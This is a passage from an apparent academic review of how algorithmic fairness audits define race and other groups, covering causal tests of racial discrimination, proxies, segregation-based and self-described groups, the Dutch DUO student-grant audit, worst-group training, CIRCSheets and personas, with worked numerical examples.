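Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, defends experiments that change signals of race. In one such experiment, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictional résumés that gave otherwise similar applicants either stereotypically Black or stereotypically white names, and found that the names affected how often employers called back. They changed a signal of race rather than anyone's race, and gave it the value it would probably have had if the applicant had been of another race. To make sure the signal worked, they surveyed people and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African American but which respondents didn't recognise as such.

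This method works even if race is a social construct. Weinberger compares race to the authenticity of a painting. An original is worth far more than a nearly identical forgery only because of how people value art. No experimenter can turn a forgery into an original, but one could list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. Buyers care about the listing as evidence of whether the painting is an original, so authenticity is more than the signals for it.

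Kohler-Hausmann earlier imagined a society in which ordinary people step off the pavement to let Royals, who wear purple capes, pass. She argued that an anthropologist who studied only the effect of capes would fail to explain why Royals are privileged. Weinberger agrees, but says that putting a cape on a commoner would still be a good test of whether pedestrians treat Royals differently. This seems right, and it is the best answer to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann when an auditor wants to check one kind of decision.

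*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* describes another approach, from Maya Sen and Omar Wasow, who treat race as a "bundle of sticks" made up of many elements, some of which an experimenter can change one at a time. The approach is meant to stop readers from blaming the racial category itself for differences between groups. Weinberger objects that it doesn't explain how experimenters chose the names in hiring experiments. They picked names that employers would associate with race, which makes a name a signal of race rather than a part of it.

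Weinberger illustrates the limits of signal manipulation with a restaging of the first presidential debate of 2016. Academics had actors of the opposite sex copy Hillary Clinton's and Donald Trump's words and gestures. Many audience members reacted more negatively to the male "Clinton" than they had to the real one, and wondered why he smiled so much. This doesn't prove that viewers of the original debate were free of sexism, because people read a man's smile differently from a woman's.

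The test might have been fairer if the male actor had smiled less. But the director would then have had to adjust every gesture that people read differently in men and women, and the actor would soon no longer have been playing the same character. Weinberger accepts that the question has no clear causal answer when the list of signals has no clear end. He also admits that his method cannot separate the effects of race from those of class.

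The same limit applies to software audits. An auditor can easily change the name on a résumé and rerun the hiring model, but it is much harder to say what a video interview would look like if the candidate were of another race.

### The case for withholding judgement

The philosopher Alexander Tolbert thinks it is reasonable not to take a position on whether race causes anything. One reason is a lack of overlap between groups. To separate the effect of race from the effect of wealth, a researcher needs to compare Black and white people at every level of wealth. In a very unequal society, some combinations of race and wealth hardly exist, so the worse the discrimination, the less a researcher can learn about its effects from such data.

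Race is also hard to treat as a cause because its categories are ambiguous. Total cholesterol combines one kind that raises the risk of heart disease with another that lowers it, so an increase in the total has no single effect on that risk. Similarly, "Black" in American data covers both recent Nigerian immigrants, who are often highly educated, and the descendants of enslaved people, whose families had far less chance to build wealth.

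A critic could say that wealth is a result of race, so researchers who want the whole effect of race shouldn't hold wealth fixed and don't need the overlap. Tolbert replies that if unequal treatment creates racial groups, wealth also helps determine race. Researchers could avoid this circularity by dating the variables, so that wealth in one year affects a person's race in the next, but they would then have to hold the earlier wealth fixed and would need the overlap again.

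Tolbert's caution is justified for claims that rest on surveys of a divided society. But his conclusion covers every effect of race, and it is too strong for those measured in résumé experiments. Experimenters can pair any name with any qualifications, so they don't have to find real people with each combination.

### Whether changing perceived race avoids the objection

Kusner and colleagues suggest that experimenters can intervene on how people perceive race. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people disagree about what race is, so they also disagree about what they are perceiving. In *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* (2025), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that every test of discrimination relies on a theory of what race is and a view of what just treatment would be, and that researchers rarely state either. They don't consider such tests impossible or misguided.

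One of their examples is a prosecutor who reads a file about an arrest in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. They argue that this location makes a Black suspect "expected" and a white suspect "unexpected". A researcher who changes only the suspect's race therefore also changes how typical the case looks.

The usual premise of causal tests, as *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) puts it, is that the researcher must ask what would have happened if a person's race "and only their race" had been different. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, rejects this premise and argues that race has a family of effects, all of them causal. Suppose that the prosecutor would bring charges at these rates:

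| Place of arrest | Black suspects | White suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Brownsville | 70% | 60% |
| Upper East Side (rich and largely white) | 50% | 40% |

The all-else-equal effect compares Black and white suspects from the same place, and is 10 percentage points in both places. Leavitt's within-race effect lets place vary with race, as it does in reality. If 80 per cent of the Black suspects and 20 per cent of the white suspects come from Brownsville, the average charging rates are 66 per cent for Black suspects and 44 per cent for white suspects, so the effect is 22 points. Both effects are causal because they describe how the same prosecutor would respond to different files.

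The choice between the within-race measure and the all-else-equal measure can change a finding. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on Spanish-language campaigning and found that Hispanic voters favoured Hispanic candidates on the first measure but not on the second. He also discusses a study of French employers that compared a Muslim applicant with a Christian one, both of Senegalese origin. This isolates religion, but the French debate is mostly about Muslims of North African origin and Christians of European origin, and the study included neither group.

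Leavitt defines who is white by descent, actual or presumed, because he needs a definition that doesn't depend on neighbourhood. A white suspect from Brownsville is therefore unusual but still white. If one accepts this definition, an experiment that changes perceived race avoids the charge that it has no coherent treatment, but the researcher still has to decide what else should change along with race.

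### Which variables count as race

Of the 22 points in the prosecutor's case, 12 come from the place of arrest. An analyst who treats neighbourhood as separate from race will report 10 points of racial discrimination, while one who treats it as part of race will report 22.

Lily Hu has written separately about when a decision based on something correlated with race is a decision based on race. According to Leavitt, she starts from what she calls a "thick constructivist" conception of race, in which a racial category includes both membership and the attributes that tend to go with it. On this view, a lender that marks down mostly Black neighbourhoods may be acting on race itself rather than a proxy for it. But the view needs a limit, because so many features are correlated with race. Without one, a lender that refused someone because of three recent defaults would also be acting on race.

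*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, argues that no formal property can set this limit. American judges have called location and ancestry proxies for race, but have declined to do so for pending criminal charges or for certain hairstyles strongly associated with race. Software developers now make similar decisions using what the article calls their "racial intuition".

The article also argues that proxies helped to create racial categories. In Bhagat Singh Thind's case, the appeals court judges asked the Supreme Court whether a "high-caste Hindu, of full Indian blood", born in Amritsar, was white. The judges treated caste, religion, ancestry and birthplace as evidence of his race, though these might look like proxies for race in a modern dataset.

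Some researchers try to remove race from every input so that they don't have to define proxies. A developer could record each applicant's income as the difference from the average for their racial group, so that average recorded income no longer differs by race. The article objects that this treats race as separate from the features that people once used to assign it. The subtraction is valid arithmetic, but it is hard to see why the result should count as free of race.

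Other researchers leave the inputs unchanged and compare the model's results for each group. They then have to decide how large a gap to allow. According to the article, a developer who accepts some gap as natural may build a belief in innate racial differences into the model.

Statistical rules for finding proxies also require judgement. Sharma's threshold depends on a ratio that someone has to choose, and a feature that passes it may still be a fair reason to refuse a loan. Regoli and colleagues list both the assumed causal structure and the use of human attributes as causes among the questions that society has yet to settle.

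An auditor can at least report whether they counted each variable as race, as a proxy for race or as neither, and why. A lender might treat names as signals of race, ZIP codes as part of what race means in a segregated city, and past defaults as a separate reason for refusal. Someone else might say that ZIP codes are a legitimate measure of property risk. The auditor can calculate the racial gap under both views and publish both figures.

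## Finding groups without starting from official categories

An auditor who can't decide whether a ZIP code counts as part of race could instead find out which kinds of people live apart and compare how a model treats them. Benthall and Haynes proposed this to resolve their dilemma that racial labels entrench race but ignoring race leaves racial inequality in place. Other researchers look for groups in a model's decisions or in people's descriptions of themselves. Some try to protect badly served people without naming any groups, and others would keep the official categories but make developers explain them.

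### Groups based on segregation

Sociologists usually need racial labels to measure segregation. The most widely used measure, the dissimilarity index, is

D = ½ Σ | wᵢ/W − bᵢ/B |

where wᵢ and bᵢ are the numbers of white and Black residents in district i, and W and B are the totals for the city. If 80 of 100 white residents live in one district and 80 of 100 Black residents live in the other, D is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. It would be 0 if both groups were spread in the same way, and 1 if no district contained both.

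Benthall and Haynes want to detect segregation without w and b. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Describe each resident by yes-or-no features related to appearance, class and national origin. Photographs might supply the information on appearance.
2. Add up the features of everyone in a district and rescale the totals, so that each district has a profile.
3. Find the first principal component of the profiles, which is the weighted combination of features on which the districts differ most.
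4. Give each resident a score using the same weights.
5. Split the residents at some threshold, and use the two sides as the values of A in an ordinary fairness test.

Take four districts of equal size and two features, darker skin and low income.

| District | Residents with darker skin | Residents with low incomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | 10% | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | 10% |

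Each feature has an average of 50 per cent and a variance of 0.125 across the districts, and the covariance between them is 0.12. Because the features vary equally and rise and fall together, the first component gives them equal weight. Its variance is 0.125 + 0.12 = 0.245, which is 98 per cent of the total of 0.25.

With equal weights, a resident's score depends only on how many of the two features they have. Residents with both score above the average, and residents with neither score below it. Benthall and Haynes do not specify a threshold, but if the analyst cuts at the average, anyone with exactly one feature falls on the dividing line. If skin colour and income are unrelated within each district, that is 26 per cent of the city. A well-paid resident with darker skin gets the same score as a poor resident with lighter skin, and the analyst still has to assign both to a group.

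This can hide part of a gap. If a lender approves 40 per cent of people with darker skin and 60 per cent of people with lighter skin, whatever their income, the true gap is 20 points. The gap between the algorithm's two groups is only about 16 points, whichever side of the line the analyst chooses for people with one feature. The example matters because racial disadvantage is not just a matter of class. Benthall and Haynes themselves cite research by Raj Chetty and colleagues, who found that Black children were less likely to move up the income scale than white children from similar families on the same city block. (The difference came entirely from boys.)

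The districts may also differ most in something that has nothing to do with race. Suppose that everyone in districts 1 and 3 is a student and nobody in the other two is. Student status has a variance of 0.25, slightly more than 0.245, and is unrelated to the other two features across the districts. If the analyst includes it, the first component consists of student status alone, and the algorithm compares students with everyone else. The pattern of skin colour and income moves to the second component. Benthall and Haynes expect later components to reflect other kinds of segregation, but somebody must choose which component to use. The analyst could avoid the problem here by leaving student status out of the data, but that is also a decision about which groups matter.

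Benthall and Haynes recognise that the components might not match any racial category. They suggest collecting racial labels for one population and checking how well the components predict them. If the algorithm found a segregated group that nobody had recognised, they would count this as a benefit because it might reveal a new form of discrimination. However, segregation can also be voluntary. For example, students often choose to live near other students.

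Benthall and Haynes suggest a similar method for people connected through a social network. The analyst adds together the features of each connected pair, finds the principal components of these sums, and again splits people at a threshold. The sums vary more for features that friends tend to share. If half the population has a feature and people choose friends without regard to it, the sum for a pair has a variance of 0.5. If people befriend only those who match them on the feature, every sum is 0 or 2 and the variance is 1.

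The analyst can then measure how segregated the resulting groups are with the assortativity coefficient:

r = (Σ eᵢᵢ − Σ aᵢbᵢ) ÷ (1 − Σ aᵢbᵢ)

Here eᵢᵢ is the share of all ties that connect two members of group i, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the shares of tie-ends that belong to group i. If two groups are the same size and 90 per cent of ties are within a group, r is (0.9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. A value of 0 means people mix at random, and 1 means every tie is within a group.

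The network method may overlook small minorities unless the analyst corrects for how common each feature is. If 5 per cent of people have a feature and are friends only with each other, the variance of the sums is 0.19. Without the correction, this feature would count for less than one that half the population has and that makes no difference to friendship, for which the variance is 0.5.

Benthall and Haynes did not build or test either version. *Group fairness without demographics using social networks* (2023) later explored a related idea, using social ties instead of demographic labels.

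### Clusters in a Dutch student grant system

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tested a different method on a real case. It looks for groups that an algorithm treats differently, rather than groups that live apart. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch education agency, DUO, scored students who received a grant for living away from their parents and used the scores to choose whom to investigate for fraud. The scores depended only on type of education, age and distance to the parents' address. Vocational students, younger students and students who lived near their parents got higher scores.

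The rule did not mention ethnicity, but it disadvantaged students with a non-European migration background, meaning that they or a parent were born outside Europe. In 2024 the Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

Holstege and colleagues used a clustering program that starts with all students in one group. It repeatedly takes the group in which "high risk" labels vary most and splits it in two, putting students with similar characteristics together. It stops when another split would make the groups too small. A program that searches for differences between groups will nearly always find some, so they kept back 20 per cent of the students to test whether the differences appeared among them too. Their main analysis covered 214,599 students from 2014.

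| Cluster | Students | Labelled high-risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, typically far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, on average closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The program was not given students' backgrounds, yet the cluster that fared worst had by far the largest share of students with non-European backgrounds. This is encouraging, but the program grouped students by the same three facts that DUO's rule used, so it was bound to recover something close to the rule. Anyone who had read the rule would have known that it gave high scores to vocational students living near their parents.

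Neither the rule nor the clusters show the connection with ethnicity. Holstege and colleagues had no record of any individual student's background. They could estimate the last column only because the national statistics office gave them totals for each combination of education, age and distance.

The clusters also match the affected group only loosely. By these percentages, about 35 per cent of students with non-European backgrounds were in the worst cluster and about half were in the middle one. If background made no difference within a cluster, 28 per cent of students with non-European backgrounds and 18 per cent of other students would have been labelled high-risk. That gap of roughly 10 points between the groups the government's apology was about is much smaller than the 47-point gap between the best and worst clusters.

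Holstege and colleagues present the tool as a starting point for discussion among experts, and say that it cannot establish unlawful discrimination by itself. Like Kearns and colleagues' search for the worst-treated subgroup, it helps people find groups to investigate.

### Groups built from people's own descriptions

Another approach is to ask people who they are. Belitz, Ocumpaugh and colleagues (2023), in *Constructing categories*, propose building groups by drawing on both surveys and interviews with the people an algorithm affects and what sociologists know about identity. Their example is MATHia, a program that teaches math in American schools and adapts to each pupil. Thinking of oneself as "not a math person" is not a legally protected characteristic, but it could well affect how a pupil learns.

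One method uses the Twenty Statements Test, a survey from 1954 that asks people to answer "Who am I?" up to 20 times. Researchers sort the answers into categories, some taken from earlier studies and some that emerge from the answers, and use interviews to add detail. They can then compare a model's accuracy across the new groups using ordinary fairness metrics. A 2023 opinion paper set out this method, and the results came later.

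Belitz, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Identity in Adaptive Learning Systems through Qualitative Data*, collected answers from 118 pupils in a small city in the north-eastern United States, after a pilot with 53. Sixty-five pupils mentioned their gender and 45 their race or ethnicity. More (79) described themselves as students in some way, and 62 mentioned intellectual interests or abilities. The researchers combined these last two kinds of answer into a category called "learning identity".

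Pupils who mentioned a learning identity completed more MATHia lessons. The correlation was weak (0.23) but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.013). Mentioning gender or race had almost no correlation with lessons completed.

These results do not show that learning identity matters more than race or gender. Belitz, Lee and colleagues compared pupils who mentioned race with pupils who didn't, and did not compare Black pupils with white pupils. It is also unclear whether learning identity affects progress or progress affects learning identity, since a pupil who gets through the lessons quickly has more reason to write "I am good at math".

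The answers revealed detail that the school's records lacked. Some pupils listed as African-American called themselves Black or named a particular country, and five had ethnic identities that did not fit American racial categories. But 43 of the 70 pupils listed as African-American gave no racial or ethnic answer. An auditor who relied only on what pupils said about themselves would not know that most of these 70 pupils were Black, although their teachers would.

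In *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Affect Detectors with Constructed Categories of Student Identity*, Nasiar, Belitz and colleagues (2025) used such groups in a fairness test. They built programs that infer from a pupil's activity in MATHia whether the pupil is bored, confused, frustrated or concentrating, using classroom observers' judgements as the correct answers. They surveyed 219 pupils and had enough data to analyse 95. They measured accuracy by AUC, which is the chance that a program ranks a randomly chosen moment of, for example, confusion above a randomly chosen moment without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

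The confusion detector scored 0.72 for boys, 0.62 for girls, and 0.55 for pupils from one West African country. The boredom detector scored 0.56 for pupils who described themselves positively as learners and 0.74 for those who described themselves neutrally, for example as "student". Across all detectors and two measures of accuracy, Nasiar and colleagues found differences of at least 0.1 in 13 of 48 comparisons by learner identity, compared with 4 of 24 by gender and 3 of 24 by race.

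Small group sizes explain some of the differences in detector performance between groups. Only ten pupils described themselves negatively as learners, and the frustration detector's AUC for them was 0.94, the highest in the study. Observers recorded frustration 42 times among 163 pupils, so a group of ten would typically supply two or three cases. Nasiar and colleagues call such differences signals to check in larger samples, not proof of bias. The study is a good reason to ask about learner identity in schools, but weak evidence that learner identity matters more than race or gender.

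### Protecting the worst-off without labels

A developer might also try to protect whoever fares worst without knowing who they are. Ordinary training minimises average error, which can sacrifice a minority. Suppose that one speech recognition model makes errors for 5 per cent of a majority's words and 25 per cent of a minority's, and that the minority makes up a tenth of users. Its average error is 7 per cent. A second model with error rates of 8 and 12 per cent has an average of 8.4 per cent, so ordinary training prefers the first. A developer who cares about the worst-off group instead chooses the model θ that achieves

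min over θ of max over g of E[ loss(θ) | g ]

where g ranges over the groups. This rule picks the second model, because its worst group has an error rate of 12 per cent instead of 25.

The formula still needs groups to be specified in advance. In 2018, Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues removed that requirement by protecting every possible group above some minimum size, such as a tenth of users. They worried that badly served users would leave, so the next round of training data would contain fewer of them and the service would get even worse for those who stayed. *FAST-CAD* (2025), a paper on a system for diagnosing strokes, credits their method with preventing this decline.

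However, the people with the highest errors may have little in common, and some may have mislabelled records. In 2020 Preethi Lahoti and colleagues trained a second program to find combinations of features where errors are frequent, so that training would concentrate on those combinations rather than on isolated mistakes. Holstege and colleagues add that methods that protect the worst-off do not always satisfy parity metrics. In the speech example, the second model still has a gap of 4 points.

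Work since 2025 has not removed the need to know who the groups are. *FAST-CAD* protects the worst-off of 12 groups defined in advance by age, sex and whether the patient is sitting or sleeping. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) has a program learn its own groups, and proves a limit on how much worse the result can be than one based on the true sensitive attribute. The limit depends on how much the learned groups differ from the true ones. The method is meant for developers without demographic data, but they can't measure this difference, so the limit gives them little reassurance.

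Looking beyond known groups is still reasonable. In *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk review 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI and argue that testing only legally protected groups assumes that researchers already know who is at risk.

### Keeping the categories and documenting them

Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, would keep existing racial categories but have developers fill in a questionnaire about them, called a CIRCSheet. Developers report which categories a dataset uses and why, who decided each person's race, how they treated people of more than one race, and in which countries they expect others to use the data. They also describe their own backgrounds and list whom they consulted.

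The same word can refer to different people in different countries. In Australia, "Black" can refer to Aboriginal people. If an American company tested its software on an Australian dataset with a column for Black people, it might conclude that the software worked for African Americans even though the data included none.

To see how much the make-up of a broad category matters, Mickel also trained several models on the COMPAS data, each on a different selection of defendants. None of the models used race as an input.

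| Defendants in the training data | Overall accuracy | Black defendants wrongly predicted to reoffend | Hispanic defendants wrongly predicted to reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 67.8% | 39.7% | 22.8% |
| White and Hispanic | 67.7% | 34.8% | 15.8% |
| Black and Hispanic | 67.4% | 41.6% | 21.1% |

The last two columns give the share of people who did not reoffend but were predicted to. Overall accuracy hardly changed, while the error rate for Black defendants varied by almost 7 points. A developer who reports only "white and non-white" could have used either of the first two selections. But race was not an input to the models, so relabelling people would not have changed the predictions. The experiment therefore shows the effect of leaving people out of the data, which is a slightly different problem from defining a category badly.

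When Mickel completed a CIRCSheet for COMPAS, many of the answers were "unclear" or "unknown", including who determined each defendant's race. These answers still help a researcher decide whether to rely on the race column, but they don't make the column more reliable. Mickel warns that the sheet would be less useful if developers treated it as one more checklist.

### Personas

Designers of websites and apps often write a persona, a short profile of a fictional user, to remind themselves whom they are designing for. Decker, Wegner and Leicht-Scholten (2024), in *Challenging "Subgroup Fairness"*, propose using personas in fairness work. They borrow the example of "Lea" from the design of a learning platform for women in technology. She is ambitious and well organised, has two children and a husband who works part-time, and is annoyed by gender stereotypes.

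Decker and colleagues object that Belitz, Ocumpaugh and colleagues still produce separate categories, which an analyst may study one at a time. They propose personas instead, because a persona describes the different parts of a person's life together. They want the people affected to help write the personas, and want some personas to describe privileged people, so that everyone can roughly recognise themselves in at least one. They had not yet tried the idea, and they admit that it would be expensive and that personas can reproduce stereotypes.

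A persona probably can't replace the sensitive attribute. A lender can run Lea's details through its model, but a single score doesn't show whether people like her do worse than others. To find out, the lender would have to match each real applicant to the nearest persona and compare approval rates. The personas would then be the values in column A, with less clear boundaries than most official categories. They seem more useful earlier, when a team is deciding which attributes to test.

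### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Does it find known disadvantage? | Can people understand and contest the groups? | Does it fit existing law? | Does it need more sensitive data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segregation-based groups | Untested | With difficulty | Poorly | Yes |
| Clusters of decisions | Partly, in one case | Yes, if the features are few and plain | Only with demographic data added | No, but interpreting them does |
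| Self-described groups | Some signs, in small samples | Mostly | Partly | Often |
| Protecting the worst-off without labels | Impossible to tell without labels | No | Poorly | No |
| CIRCSheets | Only if the categories capture it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Personas | Untested | Yes, if people help write them | Not as a test | Interviews, usually |

The proposals that use the least familiar groups are the hardest to contest. A refused applicant could understand "darker skin or a low income", but could not organise around a component that weights 50 features. The Dutch clusters were understandable because they were based on three ordinary facts, and participants in John-Mathews and colleagues' critical space could have debated them. Self-descriptions are even easier to recognise, although the researchers, not the pupils, decided that "honors student" and "good at math" belonged together.

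Legal claims of discrimination mostly need a protected characteristic. Holstege and colleagues cite a 2012 case in which the EU's Court of Justice found that a Spanish pension rule indirectly discriminated against women because it disadvantaged part-time workers, more than 80 per cent of whom were women. Part-time status alone would not have supported the claim. Similarly, a Dutch student could not bring a claim merely for belonging to the worst cluster. Wachter identified this gap in the law for groups that algorithms create.

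Segregation-based groups carry the opposite risk under American law. According to *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, programmers leave race out of their models to comply with the law's "colorblind impulses". A lender that adjusted its decisions using race-like groups might therefore face the same objection as one that used race, especially if its developers had designed the groups to track racial segregation.

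Grouping people without a race column can also require a lot of other data. Benthall and Haynes's method would need data on every resident's appearance, class and ancestry, and they note that many jurisdictions protect data on appearance and genes as biometric data. Free-text answers can disclose any kind of personal information. In the pilot for the MATHia survey, some answers mentioned sexual orientation, and Nasiar and colleagues did not name the West African country their pupils mentioned, so that nobody could identify the school district.

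The Dutch audit handled this best, because the statistics office released only totals, rounded to the nearest ten, and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people. Other auditors could copy the arrangement by searching for badly treated clusters in ordinary data and then asking a statistics office for the makeup of each cluster. This would work for migration background in the Netherlands, because the state records where people and their parents were born, but not for race in France, where the statistics office has no totals by race.
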